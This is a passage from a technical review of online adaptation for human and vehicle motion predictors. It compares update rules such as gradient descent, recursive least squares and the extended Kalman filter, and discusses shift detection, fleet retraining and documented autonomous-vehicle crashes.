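### Results on people, arms and vehicles

For the main experiments, Abduweili and Liu trained a small network of about 7,800 weights to predict two seconds ahead from one second of motion. During the test, they updated only its normalisation layer, which rescales the signals inside the network, one gradient step at a time. The buffer held 1,000 samples. The table gives the root-mean-squared error, the square root of the MSE, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds.

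| Method | THÖR (m) | Assembly (cm) | NGSIM (m) | Robot arm (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 1.208 | 1.324 | 1.203 | 0.257 |
| Latest sample | 0.891 | 1.191 | 0.963 | 0.214 |
| Random past samples | 0.914 | 1.188 | 0.985 | 0.210 |
| Most similar sample | 0.839 | 1.180 | 0.901 | 0.193 |

Learning from the latest sample lowered error by 10–26% compared with the frozen model. Switching to the most similar sample lowered it by a further 6% on THÖR, 1% on Assembly, 6% on NGSIM and 10% on the robot arm, whose data repeats most clearly. The search raised the time per update on THÖR only from 2.7 to 3.4 milliseconds.

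A better update rule reduced the error about as much as a better sample did. A Kalman-filter update on the latest sample gave errors of 0.895 m on NGSIM and 0.191 rad on the robot arm, slightly below the results for the most similar sample in the table. Combining the Kalman-filter update with the most similar sample gave the lowest errors, at 0.831 m on THÖR, 1.179 cm on Assembly, 0.866 m on NGSIM and 0.179 rad on the robot arm.

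Abduweili and Liu also added their method to Pishgu, a larger predictor, on NGSIM. The error fell from 0.15 to 0.13 m at one second ahead and from 1.74 to 1.41 m at five seconds. The comparison does not include a version that learns from the latest sample, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the choice of sample.

These experiments provide little evidence about time variance. On THÖR, the network was trained on three people and tested on six others. On Assembly, it was trained on two tasks and tested on three others, and on NGSIM the test vehicles were mostly new. These differences, like worker A's, are present from the start of the test. No baseline adapts to the new person for a minute and then stops updating, so the results cannot show whether continued updates were necessary.

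### Sudden changes, late labels and an unknown δ

The bound assumes that behaviour never changes abruptly. If a worker picks up a different tool and the hand's path shifts by 300 mm in one step, δ must be at least 300 mm per step, and the bound then allows an error of 3 m for a sample only ten steps old. But samples taken since the change are reliable, and only the earlier ones are misleading.

Selecting samples by similarity alone could prolong the transient error. At 20 readings per second, a buffer of 1,000 samples covers 50 seconds, so after the tool change the most similar input may come from before it. The update then moves the weights back towards the old behaviour. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that their method works well only when behaviour changes slowly.

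A sudden movement can also raise the error, but it changes X and can happen while f stays the same. Liu and colleagues report that their model still makes larger errors on some collision-related actions with abrupt transitions, but those errors alone are not evidence of a large δ.

K can also fail, because nearly identical inputs can lead to different futures, and K would then have to be very large. For example, two drivers may approach an amber light at almost the same speed, but one stops and the other continues.

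The label delay makes the samples older. The bound uses the fitting error over the whole predicted path, so with a horizon of 40 steps, the newest sample with a complete label is 40 steps old, and the age term is at least 40δ.

In *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*, Zhao and Shen (2024) measured the effect of this delay on five datasets from outside robotics, including weather and electricity use. They updated three forecasting models with the newest fully labelled sample, and then with the previous step's sample, as if its label were already complete. Mean squared error was on average 107% higher with the fully labelled sample, and the gap tended to grow with the horizon. However, the previous step's label contains all but one of the values the model had to predict next, so part of the gap comes from this overlap rather than from drift.

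For driving, *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* varied the number of recent steps used in each update and measured the error over the same number of future steps. The improvement peaked at three steps, or 0.3 seconds, where adaptation cut the error by 20.5% at an intersection and 28% at a roundabout. The paper attributes the smaller improvement with more steps to the growing gap between old and current behaviour, though the longer forecasts being scored may also explain some of it. Adaptation barely reduced the error over the full three-second horizon.

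All this work assumes slow change without measuring it. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) call it unrealistic to assume a known limit on the drift, and give a method that doesn't need one. It starts with the most recent sample and keeps doubling the number of samples as long as the newer half gives nearly the same estimates as the whole set. When the two differ by more than chance explains, the method stops and uses the smaller set. They prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best achievable by a method that knows the drift in advance. The proof requires independent samples, but consecutive motion samples overlap.

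### How fast drivers and workers change

*Memory effects in microscopic traffic models and wide scattering in flow-density data* (Treiber and Helbing, 2003) models drivers who keep a longer time gap to the car ahead after some time in heavy traffic. Their preferred gap is 0.85 seconds in free traffic and can grow by a factor of up to 1.8, with an adaptation time of 600 seconds. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) uses an adaptation time of five minutes for the same effect.

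These values allow a rough estimate of δ. For a driver who slows from free-flowing traffic to a steady 36 km/h, the preferred gap would grow from 0.85 towards about 1.33 seconds. The following distance at that speed would increase by about 0.45 m after one minute and 3 m after ten. At 10 readings per second, it would initially grow by less than 1 mm per step, and a forecast a few seconds ahead would change by even less. A sample from the last minute is therefore still a fair guide to this driver, unlike one from before the slowdown.

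A driver's behavior can vary without drifting. *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) cites evidence that fluctuations in car-following come mainly from inconsistency within each driver rather than differences between drivers. If a driver responds differently from one minute to the next without any trend, neither the latest nor the most similar sample will predict the next response well.

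The behaviour of surrounding traffic can also change over months or years. *MetaFollower* (2024) describes an analysis of Waymo data in which human drivers followed automated cars at shorter time gaps than they followed human-driven ones. A predictor that does not distinguish between the two would face a change in drivers' average behaviour as automated cars become more common.

Fatigue measurably changes how workers move, but the effect appears small. Yang, Leitkam and Côté (2019), in *Effects of different fatigue locations on upper body kinematics and inter-joint coordination*, had 17 adults repeat a pointing task before and after exercises that fatigued the elbow, shoulder or trunk. The variability of the trunk's sideways lean rose by 0.1°, which is less than 1 mm at the shoulder, about half a metre from the hip. By comparison, Liu and colleagues' errors on CHICO are about 79 mm at one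 second ahead. Other joints may change more. Dupuis, Sole and colleagues (2021), in *Fatigue, induced via repetitive upper-limb motor tasks, influences trunk and shoulder kinematics*, also found altered trunk and shoulder motion in a reaching task with 40 participants.

Practice with a partner is another cause of change over time. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups* (2024), a study of people working together, recommends that robots behave consistently from one repetition to the next but allow for changes in human performance over several repetitions.

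Some changes repeat on a schedule, and a model can learn them in advance. *Long-Term Human Motion Prediction Using Spatio-Temporal Maps of Dynamics* (Zhu, Rudenko and colleagues, 2025) predicts pedestrians' paths in a Japanese shopping mall from maps of how people usually move at each spot. Replacing one all-day map with a separate map for each hour cut the average displacement error (ADE) over 60 seconds from 5.56 to 5.33 m. In a university building in Edinburgh, the ADE over 20 seconds fell from 3.09 to 3.04 m. The gains are small, but they required no updates during use.

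An engineer with long recordings of individual people can test for time variance directly from the definition of δ. They find pairs of moments when one person's inputs were nearly the same, then plot the difference between the two futures against the time gap between the moments. Differences at short gaps come from randomness and imperfect matches. If the differences grow with the gap, the person's behaviour is changing. If the plot is flat but the frozen predictor's error is high, the person probably differs from the training data by a fixed amount, like worker A.

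## Deciding whether online adaptation is needed

A frozen predictor that loses accuracy on new data does not always need online adaptation. Weight updates can begin only after some of the predicted motion has happened, and they help only if the predictor is later used on the same agent or similar ones. Several alternatives take effect sooner or carry less risk.

| Option | When it starts to help | Main limit |
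|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | First prediction | Covers only situations that someone has recorded |
| Ensemble of predictors | First prediction | Computing cost |
| Model built to generalise | First prediction | Narrows the loss without removing it |
| Longer history as input | As the history builds up | Recognises only behaviour present in the training data |
| Shift detection and cautious driving | Once the track is long enough | False alarms and missed shifts |
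| Retraining the fleet | Days or weeks later | Can damage what the model already did well |
| Updating weights during use | After the first labels | Needs continued or repeated exposure |

### Preparing for shifts in advance

Broader training data is the obvious first step. In Feng and colleagues' tests, training MTR on three datasets instead of nuScenes alone cut its error on nuScenes by 21%. More data helps less with situations that hardly any recording contains.

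Some designs generalise better because they restrict the network's output, as Yao and colleagues do by representing paths as polynomials. Training on data from the new roads still helps, since their model was more accurate on Waymo when trained on Waymo than when trained on Argoverse 2.

In *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR into an ensemble without retraining them. They averaged the models' most likely paths, weighting each by its model's confidence. The ensemble was about 10% more accurate than the best single model on both nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and the gain extended to the hardest cases. About a third of the cases in each model's worst 10% were not among the worst for either of the others, which helps to explain why averaging works.

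These tests used the datasets the models had trained on, so they do not show how well an ensemble performs under a shift. Averaging can also produce a path that nobody would take. If one model predicts that a car will go straight and another predicts a right turn, the average cuts across the corner.

Disagreement between the models could serve as a warning, but the formula that Thuremella and colleagues use can fail to detect it. They compute the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of the predicted positions and set the confidence to 1/(1 + its determinant). The determinant is zero when the predictions lie on one straight line, so three models that agree on the lane but disagree by 30 m about how far the car will travel would yield full confidence.

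A longer input history lets a predictor adjust to an individual without changing its weights. For example, an input covering the last few minutes may include two earlier junctions where a driver braked late. A network trained on both early and late brakers can then forecast that the driver will brake late again. A misread position affects forecasts only until it drops out of the input. However, the main driving datasets provide only one to five seconds of history, too short to include earlier junctions, so this approach needs longer recordings.

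### Detecting a shift and driving cautiously

A vehicle can also keep its predictor unchanged, detect when a scene is unlike the training data, and slow down. De Vita and colleagues published a detector of this kind in April 2026. It tests the predictor on motion that has already happened, so it does not have to wait for labels:

1. Split the observed track into an earlier and a later half. On Argoverse, each half has ten positions.
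2. Stretch the earlier half to the length that the predictor expects by interpolating between its points, and pass it through the predictor's encoder. The encoder is the part of the network that turns a track and its surroundings into an internal summary, and it stays frozen.
3. Use an extra decoder, trained for this task, to forecast the later half from that summary.
4. Calculate the loss of this forecast, then the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The length of the gradient is the score.

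The gradient can rank scenes differently from the loss. If a simplified decoder forecasts one position y as a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, its loss is (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ln σ, leaving out a constant, and the gradient with respect to μ has size |y − μ|/σ². A forecast that misses by 1 m with a spread of 0.5 m has a loss of 1.31 and a gradient of 4. One that misses by 4 m with a spread of 4 m has a higher loss, 1.89, but a gradient of only 0.25. The first forecast has the larger gradient because it was confident and wrong. On a dataset with new cities and weather, the loss detected shifts no better than chance, while the gradient detected them fairly well.

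The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

| Test | Gradient score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather | 71.0% | 56.8% |
| Right turns, absent from training | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Left turns, absent from training | 70.3% | 55.2% |
| Fastest half of tracks, absent from training | 79.2% | 70.8% |
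| Simulated crash one second ahead, merging | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Simulated crash one second ahead, intersection | 96.1% | 67.9% |
| Simulated crash one second ahead, roundabout | 95.8% | 91.1% |

An AUROC of 71% is too low for an alarm that a vehicle acts on. If the scores for ordinary and shifted scenes follow normal distributions with equal variance, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary scenes catches only about 19% of shifted ones. With an AUROC of 96%, it catches about 80%. At ten checks per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm every two seconds for each ordinary road user. The simulated tests used equal numbers of safe and crash episodes, but crashes are much rarer on real roads, so most alarms there would be false.

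On Argoverse, the shifted scenes often had lower gradients than the ordinary ones, and the results varied between training runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge after they removed so many tracks. An alarm triggered by high scores would miss the low-gradient scenes, so an engineer first has to check on known shifts whether the score rises or falls. An unfamiliar scene may also be easy to predict, and the tests on new cities and missing turns do not measure whether the flagged forecasts were wrong.

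The detector takes 3 to 4 milliseconds per step, so computing time is not an obstacle. The vehicle must also respond strongly enough. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns robotaxis that could detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down, but not stop.

### Retraining the fleet between releases

Instead of adapting online, a company can collect recordings from its vehicles, retrain the model and send the new version to all of them. It can test each version before any vehicle uses it, whereas a vehicle that updates its own weights runs a model nobody has tested. Retraining also has risks.

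In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated updates to two learned planners, which output the vehicle's own path. They fine-tuned each planner on seven groups of driving scenes in sequence, without returning to the original training data, and tested every version in a driving simulation. The table gives the final closed-loop scores from the main run, in which the simulated car followed the planner's output. Higher scores mean better driving.

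| Update method | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|
| None (deployed version) | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tune all weights | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Fine-tune small added layers only | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Added layers, with stored samples from earlier groups | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Added layers, with limits on changes that affect earlier groups | 0.406 | 0.832 |

None of the 24 runs, which also varied the random seed and the order of the groups, measurably improved on the deployed version. The two small gains for Diffusion Planner are within the noise, and on a larger set of 630 scenes the same versions scored 0.820 and 0.829, against 0.851 for the deployed one. Training on all seven groups at once recovered much of the loss, so forgetting explains much of the damage. It does not explain the lack of improvement, because training on all the groups together still did not beat the deployed planners.

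The order of the updates also mattered. When only the added layers were trained, updating last on the group labelled "stationary" raised Diffusion Planner's average path error on the other six groups by 8.22 m. When that group came fourth, the next update largely reversed the increase.

Prediction error was a poor guide to whether an update was safe to release. PlanTF's average displacement error, the average distance between its planned and recorded paths, improved in six of its 12 runs, but its closed-loop scores fell in all 12.

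The results apply most directly to fine-tuning on new data alone. Li and colleagues did not test retraining on all the data, which a company that kept its original data could do. Their main test set could also reliably detect only large changes, of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the score. *Class-Incremental Motion Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar weakness in predictors, where fine-tuning only on a new class of road user typically worsens forecasts for the earlier classes.

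### Updating weights on the road

There appears to be no public evidence that any deployed vehicle updates its predictor's weights while driving. Companies publish little about their software, so some may do this without disclosing it. The research so far relies on recordings and simulation.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) updates six models that plan a car's path directly from camera images. Part of each update comes from comparing an earlier plan with where the car actually went. Heavy artificial noise in the images raised one model's average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 m, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25 m.

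Across the six models, adaptation recovered an average of 36.4% of the accuracy lost to noise. One model lifts that average with a 95% recovery, but noise had raised its error by only 0.02 m. The other five average 25%. Updates took about 20 milliseconds per frame and changed roughly 0.01% of the weights. (The paper's abstract gives 0.11%, but its own weight counts show that the figure should be per thousand.)

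These results show that updates can run fast enough for driving. They provide little evidence about adapting to other road users, because the shift was in the camera images and the feedback came from the car's own motion.

### Three failures as test cases

Three documented failures of motion prediction on public roads show how much online adaptation might have helped in practice.

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit the back of an articulated bus at about 10 mph. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car saw both of the bus's jointed sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, and then the rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and pull the rear along, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* calls the bus's behaviour "reasonable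 and predictable".

Online adaptation would probably not have helped. The error arose within a few seconds, and the car could not observe the hidden section, so it had no label for the incorrect forecast. Data from earlier buses would have helped little, because the assumption that both sections move together is usually correct.

Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release 70 days before the crash and updated all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. A better safeguard would have been to look for scenes that the previous version handled and the new one did not. Li and colleagues count such cases and found that, across PlanTF's 12 runs, the updated planners failed 146 times in scenes that the deployed version had passed, while the reverse happened 56 times.

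The strongest case for online adaptation is a pair of collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car mispredicted the pickup's motion and hit it from behind, and several minutes later a second Waymo car did the same. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the angle as persistent, so an online adapter could have detected the same error at each new position of the pickup and corrected the next forecast. The filing does not state how long either car had the pickup in view, so it is unclear whether there was enough time to adapt.

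Online adaptation in the first car would not have protected the second unless the fleet shared the updates within minutes. A simpler fix, a constant-velocity forecast from the pickup's recent positions, might have worked for both cars. The tow truck was travelling straight, so this forecast would have been roughly right whichever way the pickup was pointing. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished updating all 444 vehicles just over a month after them, on 12 January 2024.

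In the third case, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. After each switch, it discarded her tracking history and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It did not place her fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The software then held back braking for a second, and the human operator had been looking down, so prediction was not the only failure.

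Online adaptation compares a forecast with what the same object did next, so it needs an unbroken track. In the Uber crash, the software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, and until 1.2 seconds before impact, no classification had lasted longer than 1.1 seconds. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber changed the software to keep using all of those positions after a classification change. When Uber replayed the crash data, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also contained other improvements, so the replay does not show how much of the gain came from keeping the history.

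### A decision procedure

The first step is to measure how much performance the frozen predictor loses on the new data. After correcting any differences in data format, engineers can compare it with a predictor trained on that data and run the planner on both sets of forecasts. If the planner chooses nearly the same motion either way, the frozen predictor is good enough.

If the loss matters, the choice between retraining and online adaptation depends on how many agents share the shift and how long it lasts. Retraining is better for a change that affects everyone in a city, such as driving on the left, because the change produces plenty of data and will still be there after the next release. Online adaptation suits a shift specific to one person, vehicle or day, if the shift lasts longer than the predictor takes to learn it.

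The next step is to compare the time each agent stays in view, T, with the recovery time, r. In a rough model, adaptation changes nothing until r and removes the recoverable loss afterwards. Adaptation therefore helps for a fraction (T − r)/T of the time in view, or not at all if T is shorter than r. The table uses an assumed recovery time of five seconds, made up of three seconds to observe a full three-second forecast and two seconds of updates.

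| Agent | Time in view | Share of that time improved | Cost of errors in the first 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car, closing at 30 m/s from 100 m | 3.3 s | 0% | High |
| Pedestrian in the Tempe crash | 5.6 s | 11% | Very high |
| Car followed for five minutes | 300 s | 98% | Depends on the gap |
| Worker beside a robot for four hours | 14,400 s | Over 99.9% | Low if the robot starts slowly |

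Updating after each time step instead of waiting for the full forecast would shorten recovery but provide less evidence about the later part of the forecast.

Errors in the first five seconds need a separate check, because the third column can show a high percentage even when those errors are serious. Adaptation does not change them, however long the agent stays. If an error in that period could cause a crash, the vehicle needs a safeguard that works from the start, such as a larger gap or a lower speed, whether or not it also adapts. A robot can often limit the harm from early errors by moving slowly until its forecasts for a new worker become accurate.

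The worker is therefore the clearest candidate for online adaptation, and the oncoming car and the pedestrian are poor ones. The followed car is harder to judge. A frozen predictor with a longer history could use the same five minutes of driving without the risk of a bad update, so online adaptation is worth adding only if it gives lower errors than that predictor on the same recordings.

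## Choosing the update rule and the weights to update

An engineer who decides to adapt a predictor during use still has to choose how each prediction error changes the weights, and which weights may change. Most published work uses one of three update rules: gradient descent, recursive least squares or the extended Kalman filter. All three have the form

θ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₋₁ + Kₜ(yₜ − ŷₜ),

where yₜ is the position that the tracker has just measured, ŷₜ is the forecast of that position, and Kₜ is the gain, which sets how far the error moves each weight. The rules differ in how they calculate the gain.

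### Gradient descent

Gradient descent uses the gain Kₜ = ηHₜᵀ, where η is a constant learning rate that the engineer chooses and Hₜᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian Hₜ. The Jacobian has one row for each predicted number and one column for each weight, and each entry is the derivative of that prediction with respect to that weight. The weights with the most influence on the forecast therefore move furthest.

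The earlier one-weight wrist predictor forecasts the next movement as θ times the last one, x, so H = x. With θ = 1, it forecasts 10 mm after a 10 mm movement, but the wrist moves 8 mm. If η = 0.005, the weight changes by 0.005 × 10 × (−2) = −0.1, which halves the error on that sample.

The same η works badly at other speeds, because each update multiplies the error on its own sample by 1 − ηx². After a 1 mm movement the factor is 0.995, so the predictor learns almost nothing. After a 25 mm movement it is −2.1, so the update overshoots and leaves an error about twice as large in the opposite direction. Updating on any movement longer than 20 mm increases the error. An η that is safe for the fastest movements is too small for the slow ones.

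Gradient descent takes little compute and can update any layer, but its gain does not depend on how well earlier samples have determined the weights. Variants such as Adam rescale each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, but the engineer still has to choose a learning rate. *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* reports that the performance of its gradient-descent baseline depended heavily on the step size.

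### Recursive least squares on the last layer

Recursive least squares (RLS) calculates the gain from the data. It relies on a property of the last layer in most networks, which multiplies a list of features φ, the outputs of the layer before, by its weights and adds up the results. Each predicted number is then φᵀθ, which is linear in θ. The best weights for everything observed so far minimise

Σᵢ λᵗ⁻ⁱ(yᵢ − φᵢᵀθ)²,

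where the forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older samples count for less. Because the forecast is linear in θ, this sum forms a bowl with a single lowest point. RLS moves to the new lowest point after each sample, without storing the old ones:

Fₜ = (1/λ)[Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₁φₜφₜᵀFₜ₋₁ / (λ + φₜᵀFₜ₋₁φₜ)]

θ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₋₁ + Fₜφₜ(yₜ − φₜᵀθ̂ₜ₋₁)

The matrix F has a row and a column for each weight and shrinks in directions where past samples have determined the weights. If F stayed fixed at η times the identity matrix, the second line would be gradient descent.

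With λ = 1 and F = 0.01 in the wrist example, a 10 mm movement gives the same step as before, −0.1. If the movement is 25 mm instead, F falls to 0.0014 and the update leaves 14% of the error, with no overshoot. In general, the update leaves a fraction λ/(λ + φᵀFφ) of the error on the sample it uses, and this fraction is always between 0 and 1.

This exactness does not extend to deeper layers. Suppose a network forecasts w × max(0, ux), with u in its first layer and w in its last. The forecast depends on the product of the two weights, so the squared error is no longer a simple bowl. Changing u also changes the features the network would compute for old samples, so F would summarise outdated features.

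*Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* tested RLS on a small network that forecasts a wrist's next three positions, about 0.15 seconds ahead. Its last layer has 369 weights, 41 for each of the nine output coordinates. The baseline updated all the weights of a second network by gradient descent. The table gives the fall in mean squared error compared with the same network with its weights frozen.

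| Data | Gradient descent, all weights | RLS, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| People walking, running and jumping | 20% | 82% |
| Wrist during computer assembly | 8% | 27% |
| Simulated motion, fixed rule | 19% | 69% |
| Simulated motion, rule changing over time | 9% | 11% |

The comparison changes both the update rule and the set of weights, so it cannot show which mattered. RLS also gained least on the simulated motion that varied over time. The motion with fixed dynamics had no drift for the update to follow, so the 69% gain there probably came from correcting a poor offline fit.

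Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Human Motion Prediction*, also applied RLS to a plain linear model to separate the effect of adaptation from that of the network. With a person working beside a robot arm, the average error was 23.0 cm for a frozen network, 14.5 cm for the adapted linear model and 12.1 cm for the network with an adapted last layer. Adaptation therefore helped more than the network's features did. These errors are large for a forecast about 0.15 seconds ahead, since a hand moving at 1 m/s covers only 15 cm in that time.

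RLS fails when the features lack the information needed to predict the new behaviour. If the early layers give nearly the same features for a reach over a table and a reach under it, no choice of last-layer weights can produce different forecasts for the two. RLS can also overcorrect when a person moves again after standing still, because the samples during the pause carry little new information while dividing by λ keeps enlarging F.

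### The extended Kalman filter

The extended Kalman filter (EKF) can update weights in any layer. At each step it replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around the current weights, then applies the Kalman filter, the standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Here that quantity is the weights. Abuduweili and Liu use a modified EKF, which adds a forgetting factor. They assume that the weights wander slightly at each step, with variance σ_q, and that each measured position equals the network's output plus noise of variance σ_r. Each update has four lines:

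1. **Jacobian:** Hₜ = ∂f₁/∂θ, evaluated at the old weights θ̂ₜ₋₁ and the old input Xₜ₋₁, where f₁ is the one-step forecast. This is the straight-line approximation.
2. **Gain:** Kₜ = Pₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ(HₜPₜ₋₁Hₜᵀ + σ_r I)⁻¹. The covariance P describes how uncertain the weights are, with the variance of each weight on its diagonal. The term HPHᵀ is the uncertainty that the weights cause in the forecast. If it is large compared with σ_r, the filter attributes most of the error to wrong weights and corrects them strongly.
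3. **Weights:** θ̂ₜ = θ̂ₜ₋₁ + Kₜ(yₜ − ŷₜ).
4. **Covariance:** Pₜ = λ⁻¹(Pₜ₋₁ − KₜHₜPₜ₋₁ + σ_q I). The new sample reduces the uncertainty. Adding σ_q and dividing by λ raise it again, so the gain never shrinks to nothing.

The wrist predictor needs this treatment once it uses its own forecasts as inputs. Its forecast for the second movement ahead is then θ × θ × x = θ²x, which is not linear in θ even though the model has only one weight. Suppose θ = 1 and x = 10 mm, so this forecast is 10 mm, but the wrist moves 6.4 mm. Let P = 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight), σ_r = 4 mm², σ_q = 0 and λ = 0.98.

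1. H is the derivative of θ²x, which is 2θx = 20 mm.
2. HPH is 20 × 0.01 × 20 = 4 mm², the same as σ_r, so K = 0.01 × 20 / (4 + 4) = 0.025 per mm.
3. The error is 6.4 − 10 = −3.6 mm, so θ becomes 1 − 0.025 × 3.6 = 0.91.
4. P becomes (0.01 − 0.025 × 20 × 0.01) / 0.98 ≈ 0.0051.

With the new weight, the forecast for the same input is 0.91² × 10 ≈ 8.3 mm, roughly halfway to the true value. If another 10 mm movement follows, the gain is 0.016, so an equal error changes the weight by about a third less than before.

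The straight-line approximation loses little accuracy here, since it implied a new forecast of 8.2 mm. Its error grows with the size of the step. If the engineer set σ_r to zero and the wrist stopped completely, the approximation would imply a new forecast of 0 mm, but the actual forecast would be 2.5 mm.

*Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (2026) shows that the EKF step is a gradient-descent step with the updated covariance in place of a fixed learning rate. In the example, P is 0.005 after the sample but before the division by λ, so the gain is again 0.005 × 20 / 4 = 0.025. The modified EKF gives the same estimates as RLS if the weights enter the forecast linearly, σ_q = 0, and both start from matching values.

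The covariance matrix takes the most memory because it has n² entries for n weights. For 12,480 weights, that is 156 million numbers, or about 0.6 GB in single precision. A vehicle that kept separate weights for each of 20 surrounding cars would need 20 such matrices, or about 12 GB.

### Results on wrists and highway vehicles

Abuduweili and Liu compared the rules on two recurrent networks, which process a path one step at a time and keep a memory of earlier steps. One predicted the wrist motion of people walking, running and jumping, from 543 motion-capture recordings. The other predicted the paths of cars on a US highway, from 100 recordings. In each network, an encoder summarises the past motion, a decoder turns the summary into a predicted path, and a classifier uses the same summary to predict the intention, such as accelerating. During the test, the rules changed only the encoder's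 weights, using one new position at a time. The table gives the mean squared error and its change from the frozen network.

| Update rule | Wrists (dm²) | Change | Vehicles (m²) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 3.271 | | 2.559 | |
| Plain gradient descent | 3.185 | −3% | 2.367 | −8% |
| Adam | 3.149 | −4% | 2.402 | −6% |
| Modified EKF | 2.788 | −15% | 2.157 | −16% |
| Modified EKF with smoothing and sample screening | 2.746 | −16% | 2.092 | −18% |

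Most of the improvement came from the basic filter. Even without sample screening, it beat the gradient methods, which did use screening. However, the paper does not give the learning rates for the gradient methods' online updates, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

The best method reduced the vehicle error from about 1.60 m to 1.45 m and the wrist error from 18.1 cm to 16.6 cm. The standard deviation of the squared vehicle error was about 1.9 m² for every method, nearly as large as the average squared error, and the test set held only about ten vehicle recordings. The paper does not report whether the filter helped on most of them or only a few.

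The shift in this test was also mild. Abduweili and Liu split each dataset's recordings at random, using 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test recordings came from the same sources as the training ones. The EKF fit individual recordings better than gradient descent did, but the test did not measure how well either rule adapts to a new city or an unfamiliar worker.

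In a smaller experiment, Abuduweili, Li and Liu (2019, *Adaptable Human Intention and Trajectory Prediction for Human-Robot Collaboration*) trained a similar network on one person making a birthday card and tested it on another. An EKF-type update of the encoder reduced the squared error by 11% when it used the latest step, and by 28% (from 5.508 to 3.964 cm²) when it used the latest five. Intention forecast accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, although the update used only position errors. The encoder feeds both the trajectory and intention forecasts, so correcting it for one can help the other. The experiment had only one test person, so the variation in benefit between people can't be measured from it.

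### How many weights to update

Updating more weights lets the predictor learn changes that the last layer cannot express, but also makes it easier for a few samples to worsen its predictions. Each new highway position supplies two numbers. An encoder with 12,480 weights would therefore need at least 6,240 positions, more than ten minutes at ten readings per second, before the new data alone could determine them all. It would need many more in practice because consecutive positions are so similar.

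Until the filter has enough varied samples to determine the weights, many different weight changes fit the recent motion equally well. The starting weights and the covariance determine which change the filter makes, and that change may worsen forecasts for inputs unlike the recent ones. In the last layer of the small wrist network, each output has 41 weights, so 41 varied samples are enough, which take about two seconds to collect at 20 readings per second.

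Computing time also grows with the number of weights. These are the published times per sample:

| Study | Rule | Weights updated | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* | RLS | 369 (last layer) | 0.031 s |
| *Human Motion Prediction using Semi-adaptable Neural Networks* | Gradient descent | All | 0.375 s |
| Abuduweili and colleagues | EKF | 192 (last linear layer) | 0.03 s |
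| Abuduweili and colleagues | EKF | 12,288 (encoder) | 0.3 s |
| Abuduweili and Liu | Gradient descent | 12,480 (encoder) | 0.08 s |
| Abuduweili and Liu | EKF | 12,480 (encoder) | 0.41 s |

The first study ran in MATLAB on a desktop processor and the others used a graphics card, so the times are comparable only within a study. At ten readings per second, a system has 0.1 seconds to process each one. Updating a whole encoder with the EKF took about four times that long, so the system would have to skip most updates or run on a faster computer.

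Engineers can also limit how many parameters they adapt without restricting updates to one layer. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) does this for a network that models a quadrotor's own motion. It updates only low-rank parameters, which usually means keeping each weight matrix fixed and adding the product of two thin, adjustable matrices. For a 64 × 64 matrix, a rank of 2 gives 256 adjustable numbers instead of 4,096.

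*Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) instead predicts an agent's path by solving an optimal control problem, which finds the best path for a given objective. It updates the parameters of that problem using the same H, K and P.

Frequent updating can be harmful too. *Change-Aware Self-Adaptive AI-Aided Kalman Filters With Neural Change Point Detection* (2026) tested a neural network that estimates a ground robot's position and updates itself at every step. After more than 20,000 updates, it was less accurate than an ordinary Kalman filter. That network learned without labels, so this is weaker evidence against frequent updates in motion predictors, which receive the true position after each forecast.

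### Drivers at an intersection and a roundabout

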